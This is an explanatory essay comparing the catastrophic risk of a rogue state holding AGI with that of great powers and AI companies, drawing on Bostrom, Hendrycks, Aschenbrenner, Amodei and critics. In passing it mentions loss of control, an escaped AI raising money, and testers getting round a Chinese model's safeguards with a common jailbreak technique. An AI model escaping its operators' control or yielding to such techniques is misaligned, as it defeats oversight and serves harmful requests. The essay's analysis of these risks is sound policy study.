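# Would a rogue state with artificial general intelligence be a greater catastrophic risk than other actors?

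## What the terms mean and what is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work. Whoever controlled such a system could use it for medicine or engineering, but also to develop weapons, break into computer networks or watch a population. Much of the debate about its dangers is therefore about who will control it. One common fear is that it will be a "rogue state", a mostly American label for a government accused of defying international norms through terrorism, aggression or forbidden weapons. North Korea is the usual example. Other people fear the great powers more, or the companies that build the most capable models, or terrorist groups. Some think who controls AGI matters less than the chance of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of those who run it, in ways they cannot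 stop.

People who argue about this often confuse how dangerous an actor would be if it had AGI with how much of the overall danger comes from that actor, given the chance that it never gets AGI. A government could rank first on one question and near the bottom on the other. Answering either requires defining the terms first. "Rogue state" is the hardest to define, because politicians coined it to condemn governments and only later tried to say what it meant.

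### Where "rogue state" comes from

Robert Litwak, a scholar of American foreign policy, traces talk of "pariah" and "outlaw" states to the 1970s (Wilson Center, *Rogue states approach counterproductive claims author new book*). In the best-known early use, Ronald Reagan (1985) told the American Bar Association, just after a hostage crisis in Beirut, that Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua formed "a confederation of terrorist states". He called them "outlaw states" and said they were united by "their fanatical hatred of the United States". Within a day, the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan 'Worst Terrorist'--Castro* (1985) reported that Libyan and Nicaraguan officials had described their own countries as victims of American terrorism, and that Fidel Castro had called Reagan the "worst terrorist".

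The word "rogue" became the usual term after the Cold War. The Hoover Institution traces its first official use to a speech in Brussels, in which President Clinton warned Europeans about missiles from "rogue states such as Iran and Libya". Lake (1994), Clinton's National Security Adviser, then argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Confronting Backlash States* that the United States had to contain these regimes and eventually transform them. He named Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya, with Iraq in place of Nicaragua, which had been on Reagan's list. According to a summary in American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy*, he thought they shared aggressive and defiant behaviour, growing ties with one another, rule by coercive cliques, a "chronic inability to engage constructively with the outside world", and a siege mentality that drove them towards weapons of mass destruction.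 Madeleine Albright, Clinton's second Secretary of State, said rogue states were outside the international system "throwing, literally, hand grenades inside in order to destroy it" (quoted in Geaghan-Breiner, 2022).

In June 2000 Albright dropped the phrase "rogue states" during a radio interview and replaced it with "states of concern". The U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (2000) records that her spokesman, Richard Boucher, spent much of that day's briefing trying to explain what had changed. The same countries were still in the category and policy towards them was the same, but Boucher said "the category has outlived its usefulness" because the countries had begun to move in different directions and Washington wanted to deal with each on its merits. A reporter asked whether this weakened the case for missile defence, which the administration had justified by pointing to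 rogue states. Boucher said it did not, because some countries developing missiles did "not appear to be bound by the traditional strategic stability" that held between the United States and Russia. The worry that deterrence might fail to restrain weak states is much the same one that people now have about AGI.

The retirement lasted about a year and a half. In January 2002 George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq, Iran and North Korea and their terrorist allies formed "an axis of evil, arming to threaten the peace of the world", as quoted in Infoplease's *Outposts of Tyranny*. The word "rogue" also came back. As Vice President, Mike Pence spoke of a "wolf pack of rogue states" that included Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to Task & Purpose's *Pence Mentions 'Wolf Pack Of Rogue States'*.

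### How stable the label is

The United States keeps no official list of rogue states. The closest equivalent is the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism, which has a legal test. According to the ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, the Secretary of State must determine that a government has "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism". Listing brings limits on aid, a ban on arms exports to the country, and controls on finance and on goods with both civil and military uses. Most of the early dates below come from WGBH's *Who's on the list of state sponsors of terrorism and why* (2015) and Duck of Minerva's *Terrorism* (2005), a post on a scholars' blog. The later ones come mainly from 14ymedio's *EE UU retira a Siria de la lista de patrocinadores del terrorismo*.

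| Country | Periods on the American terrorism list |
|---|---|
| Syria | 1979–2026 |
| Libya | 1979–2006 |
| Iraq | 1979–1982, 1990–2004 |
| Cuba | 1982–2015, 2021–January 2025, and again since January 2025 |
| Iran | since 1984 |
| North Korea | 1988–2008, and again since 2017 |

Some of these moves followed a change in conduct or government. Libya came off the list after diplomacy with Washington and has stayed off. Syria came off on 24 August 2026 (Jackson and Pitas, 2026, *US removes Syria's designation as State Sponsor of Terrorism list*), after rebels overthrew the Assad government and their leader became president. Other moves are harder to explain that way. Joe Biden took Cuba off the list in the last days of his presidency and Donald Trump put it back as soon as he took office, with no apparent change in Cuba's behaviour in between. According to Duck of Minerva, Iraq came off in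 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to give it aid and trade credits.

The label "rogue state" is applied even more loosely than the terrorism list. When Reagan named five outlaw states, two of them, North Korea and Nicaragua, were not on the list, and Syria, which was on it, was not among the five. American Foreign Relations attributes Cuba's place among the rogues solely to the influence of Cuban American voters and lobbyists. It also explains that Syria was left out because Washington needed it in Middle East peace talks, and Pakistan because it was an old friend of Washington.

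People have also applied the word "rogue" more widely. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called China a "rogue actor" in 2020, and the consultancy Eurasia Group put "Rogue Russia" at the top of its risks for 2023. Turkey's president applied the term to Greece, a fellow NATO member, in 1999. William Blum, a critic of American foreign policy, applied it to the United States in a 2000 book subtitled *A Guide to the World's Only Superpower*. The linguist Noam Chomsky did the same after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020.

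### The objection, and a definition that survives it

Blum, Chomsky and the philosopher Jacques Derrida made related arguments that "rogue state" is a propaganda word that excuses the use of power by the strong and in practice picks out opponents of the United States. Their criticism has force even for readers who don't share their politics. In *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, written for the Brookings Institution, a centrist Washington think tank, O'Sullivan (2000) also found that "no objective criteria defined the term". Observers could instead work backwards from the five countries usually given the label to four shared traits: pursuit of weapons of mass destruction, support for terrorism, disregard for human rights, and vocal animosity toward the United States.

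The fourth item in the definition is what the critics object to. The other three describe conduct, which outsiders can check. They can tell whether a state has tested a nuclear weapon and when it quit a treaty. Arms shipments to a militia also leave evidence, though governments will dispute it. O'Sullivan therefore suggested applying the word to behaviours rather than regimes, so that a country could lose the label by stopping the behaviour.

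I think this reply is mostly right, but checking facts doesn't settle which facts count. A list of forbidden conduct, applied evenly, will also include countries that US officials didn't have in mind, such as Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons, and Russia, which invaded Ukraine.

For the purpose of comparing holders of AGI there is a way through. What matters is how a government would be likely to behave with a powerful new tool, and past conduct is evidence about that in a way that rudeness to Washington is not. So a rogue state, in what follows, is a government with a record of breaking or abandoning arms-control commitments, sponsoring violence abroad or committing aggression, *and* which is not a great power. The second condition has nothing to do with virtue. A great power's wealth gives it a completely different chance of getting AGI, and putting Russia or China in the same box as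 North Korea would hide the very difference that the comparison is about. (Deon Geldenhuys, a South African scholar, reached a similar boundary in 1997 from another direction: a major power cannot be a pariah, he argued, because other states are unable to isolate it.)

North Korea is the clearest case of a rogue state. In 1983 its agents killed several South Korean ministers with a bomb in Burma, and since announcing its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 it has tested nuclear weapons. Iran is the next clearest case. It has armed militias abroad, and other governments have long accused it of seeking a nuclear weapon, but its internal politics have shifted more than North Korea's, which was one of Boucher's reasons for giving up the single label. "Sanctioned state" is the better term when the only issue is whether a country can obtain chips, finance or technology,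 because it describes a legal position and implies nothing about the country's character.

### AGI, access and catastrophe

People disagree about whether AGI already exists, and the definition is ambiguous enough to allow either answer. "Most intellectual work" might mean most of the problems in a written test or most of what a skilled person does in a year at a job, and a system could do the first well before it could do the second.

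The comparison depends little on who is right in this dispute, because it is about what would happen if a given actor had AGI. The dispute does affect how an actor might get AGI, since a system has to exist before anyone can steal or rent it.

Access means being able to use an AGI for one's own ends, and an actor can come by it in several ways:

- **Building** an AGI takes engineers, money and a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.
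- **Stealing** one means copying its model weights, the numbers learned in training that hold the model's abilities. The thief still needs compute to run it.
- **Copying** can be as simple as downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may take. It can also mean distillation: training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- **Seizing** means taking over a company or data centre by force or law, which is easiest for a state that has one on its territory.
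- **Renting** means paying for use over the internet, perhaps through a front company.

A thief can keep stolen weights indefinitely, whereas a customer has the model only until the supplier notices and closes the account. A distilled copy may lack some of the original's dangerous capabilities. So "North Korea gets AGI" could describe anything from a national programme running on its own machines to a few hundred fraudulent accounts, and an argument about the first may not apply to the second.

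A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a million or more deaths, or the lasting loss of a society's ability to govern itself. This deliberately high threshold excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, and nearly any bank theft or blackout. The definition includes the loss of self-government because a holder of AGI might make a dictatorship permanent while killing far fewer than a million people.

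### The arithmetic of the comparison

With these terms in place, the comparison has three factors:

total risk = chance of access × chance of catastrophic use, given access × size of the harm

The middle factor is the actor's conditional risk. "Use" here must include catastrophes the holder causes through carelessness as well as those it intends. The chances must also cover the same period for every actor, such as the ten years after the first AGI appears, or the comparison is unfair to those that would acquire AGI late.

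An invented example shows how the factors interact. Nobody has measured these numbers, and the harm is the same in both rows.

| Actor | Chance of access | Chance of catastrophe, given access | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue state | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Great power | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |

In this example, the rogue state is ten times as dangerous as the great power if each has AGI, but it contributes only a quarter as much total risk because the great power is forty times as likely to have AGI. Someone who says "North Korea would be the worst possible holder" and someone who says "the great powers are the bigger threat" can therefore both be right, since the first is comparing how dangerous each state would be with AGI and the second is comparing total risk.

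The ranking is also fragile. The two totals would be equal if the rogue state's chance of access were 8% instead of 2%, and one successful theft of model weights might raise it that much. They would also be equal if the chance stayed at 2% but the rogue state's catastrophe were four times as large. If the rogue state could do only a tenth of the damage, because stronger states with better systems were defending against it, its total would also fall to a tenth.

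Multiplying three numbers doesn't account for how the actors affect one another. If a great power builds an AGI and a rogue state steals it, the formula counts the resulting catastrophe only toward the rogue state's risk, even though the great power made the theft possible by building the AGI. The formula also covers only one government at a time. There are several rogue states and several great powers, so its result doesn't measure the total risk from either group.

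Still, the formula helps to show what an argument is about. Pence said that the countries he called a wolf pack seek to overturn the international order, which is a claim about intentions and so about conditional risk. The columnist Daniel Larison replied, as Task & Purpose reports, that their ability to do it was "practically nil", which is a claim about capacity. Both men could have been correct. AGI is alarming here because it might give these countries that capacity.

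Claims about a regime's motives, isolation or lack of internal checks also concern conditional risk. So does the dispute over deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. Evidence about chips, talent, theft and rented models concerns the chance of access. The question of what a state could achieve with AGI while others are ahead of it mainly concerns the size of the harm. The case against great powers and AI companies starts from access, since they are the most likely to have AGI, but it also includes the conditional claim that a holder without rivals might take power and keep it. For terrorist groups, the conditional risk may be very high and the chance of access low. Uncontrolled AI fits the formula awkwardly because there is no holder whose access one could estimate, so the first factor becomes the chance that anyone loses control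 of a system.

Expert rankings of threats are judgments of total risk unless the question asks respondents to assume that the actor already has AGI. An expert who ranks rogue states low in such a ranking may think they are harmless, or may think they are a long way from getting AGI.

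## The case that a rogue state would be the most dangerous holder

People who rank a rogue state first are usually talking about conditional risk. They think a rogue state would be more likely than any other government to do something terrible with AGI if it had it. No single text sets out the whole argument. Some of it comes from the 1990s American debate about nuclear proliferation, and some from newer writing on AI and on dictators.

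### The motives argument

The first argument is that a rogue state has less to lose. A great power that used AGI to wreck the world's banks would also wreck its own trade and savings. Sanctions have already shut North Korea out of most of the global banking system, so its rulers would lose much less.

This argument has some merit, but even rogue states depend on the system they defy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for how governments should manage advanced AI, point out that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Stolen cryptocurrency is useful only if someone will exchange it for goods or dollars. These regimes also have patrons to lose. A post-Cold War essay from the Hoover Institution describes Russia cooperating with Iran, partly to earn hard currency from technology exports.

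An order to release a plague has to pass through other people, and in most governments some of them can delay it, leak it or refuse. Where officials fear a single ruler, fewer will try, so the ruler's character matters more. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that people high in the traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad often rise to power, perhaps because they are obsessed with getting it. There are four such traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness, with little guilt) and sadism. Their list of dictators who clearly showed such traits includes Saddam Hussein, Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il.

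Althaus and Baumann expect a ruler like this to be especially dangerous with advanced AI. He takes more risks, so he is more likely to ignore warning signs while his engineers build the system. He threatens more readily and compromises less, so disputes are more likely to escalate. If he won control of the world, nobody would be left to restrain him. They ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AGI and a technology that kept him alive indefinitely.

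Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Dead dictators can't be given personality tests, and historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. Political instability or extremist ideology might explain the atrocities better than the leaders' personalities. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers, such as war and reckless decisions in a crisis, "fairly weak".

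A bigger problem for ranking actors is that this argument gives a reason to fear any holder of AGI in which one unchecked person makes the decisions. North Korea fits that description, but so would a great power under a dictator. The argument's main examples, Hitler, Mao and Stalin, all ruled large and powerful countries, and its warning extends to the chief executives of companies.

Many dictators can't retire safely, since losing office may mean prison or death, so they may take extreme risks to stay in power. Suppose a ruler facing an invasion thinks that threatening to release a plague would raise his chance of survival from 5% to 20%. If he doesn't care about foreign lives, he will make the threat, however many people might die if it went wrong. But a ruler who cares that much about survival also has a strong reason not to provoke an invasion. This reasoning implies that he is most dangerous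 in a crisis, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that he is a madman who would attack for no reason.

A record of broken commitments matters because governments may one day try to limit AGI by agreement. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner explained why cheating might bring a greater advantage than it did with nuclear weapons. He was writing about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which he expected to follow soon after AGI. He observed that the superpowers kept thousands of warheads even after the arms reductions of the 1980s, so a rogue nation that secretly built a few could not fundamentally threaten them. But if a few months' lead in AI gave a decisive advantage, a secret crash programme could overturn the balance of power. A government that has already abandoned one weapons treaty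 is an obvious one to suspect of cheating. The other signatories would be tempted too, though, and Aschenbrenner expected both Washington and Beijing to give in. A rogue state would also need enough chips to run a crash programme.

The regime might also give or sell its AGI to others. Iran has armed militias abroad, and North Korea has sold missiles. Unlike a government that sells a missile, the regime could sell a copy of its model's weights and keep the original. But the sale would create a competitor whom it couldn't disarm, so a ruler who valued being the only one in his region with AGI would have a good reason to refuse.

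### How much unusual motives matter

Whether an actor's strange motives endanger everyone else depends partly on how many actors hold the same weapon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this question for technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilization is extremely likely to be devastated unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger than it is today. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade, which is a much higher threshold than a million deaths. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

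Bostrom assumes that a few actors, among states as well as individuals, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He calls them "the apocalyptic residual". Their importance grows with the number of people who have the means. If each of *n* holders independently has a chance *p* of using a weapon, then:

chance that at least one uses it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder has a 1% chance of using the technology destructively, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five holders and almost 100% with a thousand. Bostrom applies this reasoning to a nuclear first strike. If only one in a million of the actors able to launch one would choose to, he would be less alarmed that a handful of actors had the ability. When few actors hold a technology, he worries more about the kind that gives ordinary leaders a reason to attack, for example because whoever strikes first survives.

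This is a problem for the case against rogue states. There are only a few of them, so a catastrophic one is likely only if the chance for each regime is high, and the case for that has to rest entirely on their motives. Most of these rulers also fall outside Bostrom's residual, the actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them, because a ruler who would do anything to survive is unlikely to accept that harm.

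Another of Bostrom's thought experiments supports the case better. He imagines a technology that would let five semi-skilled people make a biological agent that kills billions, given a year of work. He thinks that if one success were enough to destroy civilization, this would probably happen within a few years. A cult attempting it would have to hide from the police, while a government could give its teams laboratories and police protection. A state could therefore succeed even if the technology were much harder to use.

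### What the regime could do with AGI

*Superintelligence Strategy* has one of the more detailed accounts of the harmful uses, but most of it concerns terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues define "rogue actors" as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", then discuss the danger from them under the heading "Terrorism". Their main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They use North Korea mainly as a model for how an escaped AI might get money. The mechanisms they describe still apply to a state, which would start with far more people and equipment than a cult.

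Cyberattacks need the least equipment. An AGI could search continuously for flaws in the software that runs power grids and water plants. Operators leave many of those flaws open for years because they can't interrupt service or the supplier has gone out of business. Some attacks could burn out transformers that take years to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which would make attackers less afraid of retaliation.

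An attack on finance could spread further than the attacker intended. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, tells an invented story in which hackers with a rogue state's backing release an adaptive virus into an enemy's financial services. It spreads through the AI systems on which banks, hospitals and armed forces have come to depend, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. Even this might not reach a million deaths. It would have to keep power, water or food from a large population for a long time. Martin puts the story in a category he calls "decay", which he rates as highly plausible but moderate to low in severity. He considers war the biggest threat, and his example is a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. (He says that his scores rest on intuition.)

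Biological weapons could more easily reach the threshold. A pathogen reproduces, so a small release can become a pandemic, and defenders have to develop a treatment while it spreads. Aschenbrenner quoted American assessments, current in 2024, that North Korea had a "dedicated, national level offensive program" in bioweapons but only "limited ability" to engineer organisms genetically. He guessed that the main constraint was how far a small group of top scientists could get. With AGI, the regime could add as many expert-level AI systems to that group as its chips could run.

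The pathogen would infect North Koreans too, unless the regime had prepared a vaccine or a cure. Aschenbrenner suggested that an attacker might do this and withhold the cure from the enemy, but the plan would depend on the cure working. Chemical weapons don't have this drawback because they don't spread from person to person. For the same reason, killing a million people with them would take enormous quantities (Aum Shinrikyo's sarin killed 13), and better knowledge of chemistry helps less with making and delivering those quantities.

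AGI could improve the design and guidance of drones and missiles. A drone that steers itself needs no radio link to a pilot, so jamming the link won't stop it, and one program could direct thousands at once. Aschenbrenner went as far as mosquito-sized drones that each carry poison, which assumes an AI well beyond human level. A state would also need factories to build them. He used the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead of 20 to 30 years matters in war. The American-led coalition lost 292 dead, while Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, lost between 20,000 and 50,000. But Iraq was one of the standard rogue states and it lacked the technology, so his example works against the rogue-state case. A regime that got AGI late, or had few factories, could be in the same position.

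A rogue state might gain more by threatening to use these weapons than by using them. Nuclear arms would make it dangerous for anyone to invade and take the AGI away. *Rehearsal for Crises to Come*, a 1994 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, similarly argued that North Korea's first bombs would not let it defeat the great nations in an all-out war, but that they would have to "deal very carefully" with it. A ruler protected in this way could demand money or an end to sanctions, and threaten a blackout or a plague if he didn't get it. Catastrophe would come if his target refused and he carried out the threat, or if one side misread the other. Both would be more likely with the kind of ruler Althaus and Baumann describe.

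AGI could also change how a dictator controls his own country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police to obey them, and some have fallen when the soldiers refused. Aschenbrenner feared that perfectly obedient robots would remove that risk and AI systems would assess every citizen for dissent, allowing a ruler to stay in power permanently. Some of the surveillance already exists, although people still have to make the arrests and can refuse. The Insider reports that Russia compares phone-location data with footage from face-recognition cameras, and that FindFace, a Russian face-recognition system, has appeared in Iran.

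A permanent dictatorship counts as a catastrophe under the definition used here. North Koreans already can't choose their government, though, so they would lose the hope of ever doing so. That would be a terrible loss for about 26 million people, but a great power could inflict it on many times that number.

Lastly, a regime could give the AGI, or a weapon designed with its help, to an armed group, perhaps for money or to attack without admitting it. Bostrom notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks they would probably have used them. So a ruler too cautious to start a catastrophe himself might still cause one by supplying people who had less to lose. He would be taking a large risk, since he could not control the group and his enemies might trace the weapon back to him.

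### Why this scenario comes up so often

The fear of a rogue state acquiring AGI resembles an older fear about weapons of mass destruction. By the mid-1990s, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control is Not Enough* (1996), the spread of these weapons had become a principal American security concern. The Hoover Institution's essay says people expected Western-trained scientists, or Russian scientists looking for work after the Soviet collapse, to bring the expertise to regimes that lacked it. Aschenbrenner's AI scenario is much the same, except that the regime gets the capability from stolen model weights rather than from scientists.

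Hendrycks and colleagues also borrow the remedies. They think the threat of sabotage can restrain superpowers, but they consider rogue actors "less predictable" and so want to limit what those actors can do. Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with licences for sellers, inspections, and chips that can transmit their approximate location. Companies would protect model weights from theft. The argument depends heavily on rogue actors being less predictable, and that is easier to believe of a doomsday cult than of the Kim family, which has held power in North Korea for three generations.

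Earlier fears of proliferation were partly right. Air & Space Forces Magazine warned in 1994 that other countries might not be far behind North Korea in acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and that Iran could be next. North Korea did go on to test nuclear weapons. But in 2019 Bostrom counted only nine nuclear-armed states, and he knew of no terrorist group believed to have ever possessed a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues partly credit export controls for the rarity of catastrophes from such weapons. If they are right, the warnings may have helped prevent the proliferation they predicted. The same methods may work less well for AI, because copying a file doesn't require a large industrial plant, as enriching uranium does.

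The case is also easier to make because it has a villain. The blurb at Still North Books, a bookshop, for a book on rogue regimes refers to "ruthless rogues" and a "political malignancy", and calls on the United States to lead in confronting them. A writer can illustrate AGI in the wrong hands just by mentioning North Korea, but explaining how a cautious government or a well-meaning company might cause a disaster takes longer.

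Aschenbrenner proposed that AI companies lock down their secrets and build their largest data centres in the United States instead of in dictatorships that offer easy money. He also wanted America and its allies to keep a lead of perhaps two years. He saw China as the main opponent, and cited rogue states largely as a further reason to guard model weights. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, likewise argues that the "Free World" needs a new philosophy of war to win the AGI race. How urgent such proposals are depends on when AGI arrives, and Kannegieter (2024) replied that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI as soon as 2027 relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

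None of this makes the scenario false, since someone may want export controls because the danger is real. A sensible policy doesn't make the scenario true either, since guarding model weights would be worthwhile against Chinese spies or terrorists even if every rogue state were harmless. People who share the fear also disagree about strategy. Aschenbrenner wanted a decisive American lead, while Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a bid for monopoly would provoke rivals to sabotage it. At least one of these strategies is mistaken, but knowing which one would tell us little about what North Korea would do with AGI.

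The scenario's usefulness does affect how much weight its popularity deserves. If ten officials cite it in support of export controls and all of them took it from the same few texts, they are repeating the same argument.

### What the case must establish

Anyone arguing that a rogue state would be the most dangerous holder of AGI has to show that it would be willing to cause a catastrophe, and that the likely harm would be greater than others would cause with the same AGI. The argument about motives is most convincing for blackmail and repression, from which the ruler gains directly, and least convincing for releasing a pathogen that might kill him. Showing that North Korea could design a plague doesn't establish that it would cause greater harm, because a great power could design one too, and could also build more drones and police more people.

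Total risk also depends on how likely a rogue state is to get AGI. If that is as unlikely as in the invented example above, the rogue state would pose the greater risk only if it could cause a much larger catastrophe than the great power, with a fraction of the great power's chips, factories and engineers. But Aschenbrenner thought American companies protected their model weights so badly in 2024 that, unless they changed course, North Korea or Iran could steal a superintelligence once somebody else had built it.

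## The case that leading states and AI companies are the greater danger

People who most fear the leading states and AI companies think danger depends much more on capability and power than on a government's reputation. They start from the fact that whoever builds an AGI has it before anyone can steal it, and has far more chips, money, factories and soldiers to put behind it than North Korea does.

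Leading states and AI companies could also do the most harm, so they might pose the largest total risk even if they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe once they had AGI. That likelihood may not be low, because a government or company whose AGI no rival could match would be tempted by an opportunity nobody has had before. Any good record it has comes from before it faced that temptation, so it may be a poor guide to how it would act.

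### Amodei's ranking

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ranks the actors he fears. The essay is about "powerful AI", a higher standard than AGI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei compares it to a country of 50 million geniuses that suddenly appears around 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

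One worry is that terrorists or disturbed individuals would use some of the geniuses for mass killing. Amodei thinks people should probably worry substantially more about established actors using AI to seize power or hold on to it. He looks for those with the most access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history of repression. His list runs in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP). China is second only to the United States in AI, and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
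2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. They normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round them.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres. Most of them can't build frontier models, but they could run them, perhaps by seizing the data centres.
4. AI companies. They have the models, the expertise and sometimes hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

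Amodei mentions North Korea only in an aside to the third entry, saying that it is among the more repressive countries but has "no significant AI industry at all". His list reflects both who is likely to have powerful AI and what they would do with it, so it is closer to a ranking of total risk than of conditional risk. It covers only the seizure of power, since Amodei discusses engineered diseases elsewhere in the essay.

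Democracies are second on the list, but they are also his main remedy for the danger at the top. He wants to arm them with AI against autocracies, within limits, and compares them to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects.

Amodei has an interest in the policies he recommends. He wants Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, which would handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Chhabra (2025) made the same case for Anthropic before a Senate committee, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the CCP catch up. Anthropic also has a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must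 protect themselves from their own AI*. Donald Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the company of fearmongering to influence regulators, which Amodei denies.

His interest is a good reason to check the argument before trusting the ranking, but it doesn't explain the whole list. An executive who only wanted government contracts would be unlikely to have ranked democratic governments second or included companies like his own.

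### How a lead could become permanent

Amodei's fear depends partly on the idea that a lead in AI can grow by itself. He says AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next generation of models. If each generation helps build the next, whoever is ahead may become hard to catch.

For example, suppose a developer needs twelve months to build its first generation of AGI, and each generation then takes two-thirds as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path a year later. After two years, the leader has finished its second generation and the rival its first. Eight months after that, the leader has finished its fifth and the rival its second. The rival is still a year behind, but the gap has grown from one generation to three.

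The example leaves out factors that could slow the leader down. Easy improvements run out, and new chip factories take years to build even with better software. Rivals can also copy the leader's advances. So the mechanism makes a runaway lead possible but doesn't show that one is likely, and Amodei himself calls it a risk.

The other thing he fears is a government that no longer needs people to obey it. Aschenbrenner made this point about dictators and their soldiers, but Amodei applies it to countries that could actually build the machines. He lists four tools:

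- Swarms of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army, and could also follow every citizen around.
- A surveillance system could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so.
- AI companions that know a person for years could shape that person's opinions.
- A "virtual Bismarck" could advise the ruler on strategy and diplomacy.

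A country with a monopoly on such tools might dominate all the others, and Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter it. He points out that a balance of power would protect countries from one another but would not protect people from their own governments. Each power could repress its own population indefinitely, because the population would have no comparable AI with which to resist.

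This could also begin in a democracy. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation held in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now the recordings would have been useless, because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that an automated drone army might follow an unlawful order that trained soldiers would be more likely to question.

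### Anthropic's two scenarios and the objections to them

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, applies this reasoning to the competition between the United States and China. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has cut off the smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation on which Chinese laboratories rely. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and have more leverage to persuade China to agree on safety.

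In the other scenario, Washington does little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing compensates by deploying them faster. Its hackers get into infrastructure in most of the world, and poorer countries come to depend on cheap Chinese AI.

Anthropic has evidence for the worry about repression. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric records and communications surveillance against ethnic minorities on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. An American government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show that Chinese laboratories were less careful about misuse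 by customers, but they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do with AGI.

The paper's account of the race also weakens the idea of a runaway lead. It argues that an advantage in chips compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms. Yet it describes the American lead in 2026 as only "at least several months", despite an enormous advantage in compute. Anthropic blames the loopholes. If Anthropic is right, a lead grows only while the leader can prevent copying, which it has not yet managed to do.

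Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He first pointed out that Amodei had written in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the predicted date was now 2028. Ding said he had been hearing since 2017 that AGI was two years away.

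His more important objection is that new technologies take a long time to change a country. Ding's research on earlier technologies found nothing like the speed claimed by Anthropic, which says a regime could field a new military ability within weeks. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through new weapons. Even a team of three OpenAI engineers building a product entirely from AI-written code had to spend every Friday for a while cleaning up after the AI, and an army would have much more to reorganise. He also doubts that China would be quicker than the United States, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

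Ding also objects to the choice of only two futures. People once expected the internet to spread democracy, and he thinks the belief that Chinese AI will spread dictatorship repeats the mistake in reverse. He is also not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He argues that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, and that the paper should have admitted this.

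A reader commented that, apart from one sentence, Ding had dismissed the possibility of AI repeatedly improving itself. The complaint is fair, because Ding's evidence comes from technologies that could not help to improve themselves. His evidence is still good evidence against sudden conquest, which would require factories, trained units and supplies. It is weaker evidence against a seizure of power at home, because a small group that already controlled the data centres and the security services wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to catch up.

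A simpler problem with the case against China is that a state that harshly represses its own people may have no interest in conquering other countries. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the CCP. A record of invading other countries would be better evidence of a threat to the rest of the world than a record of censorship, and some democracies have such a record too.

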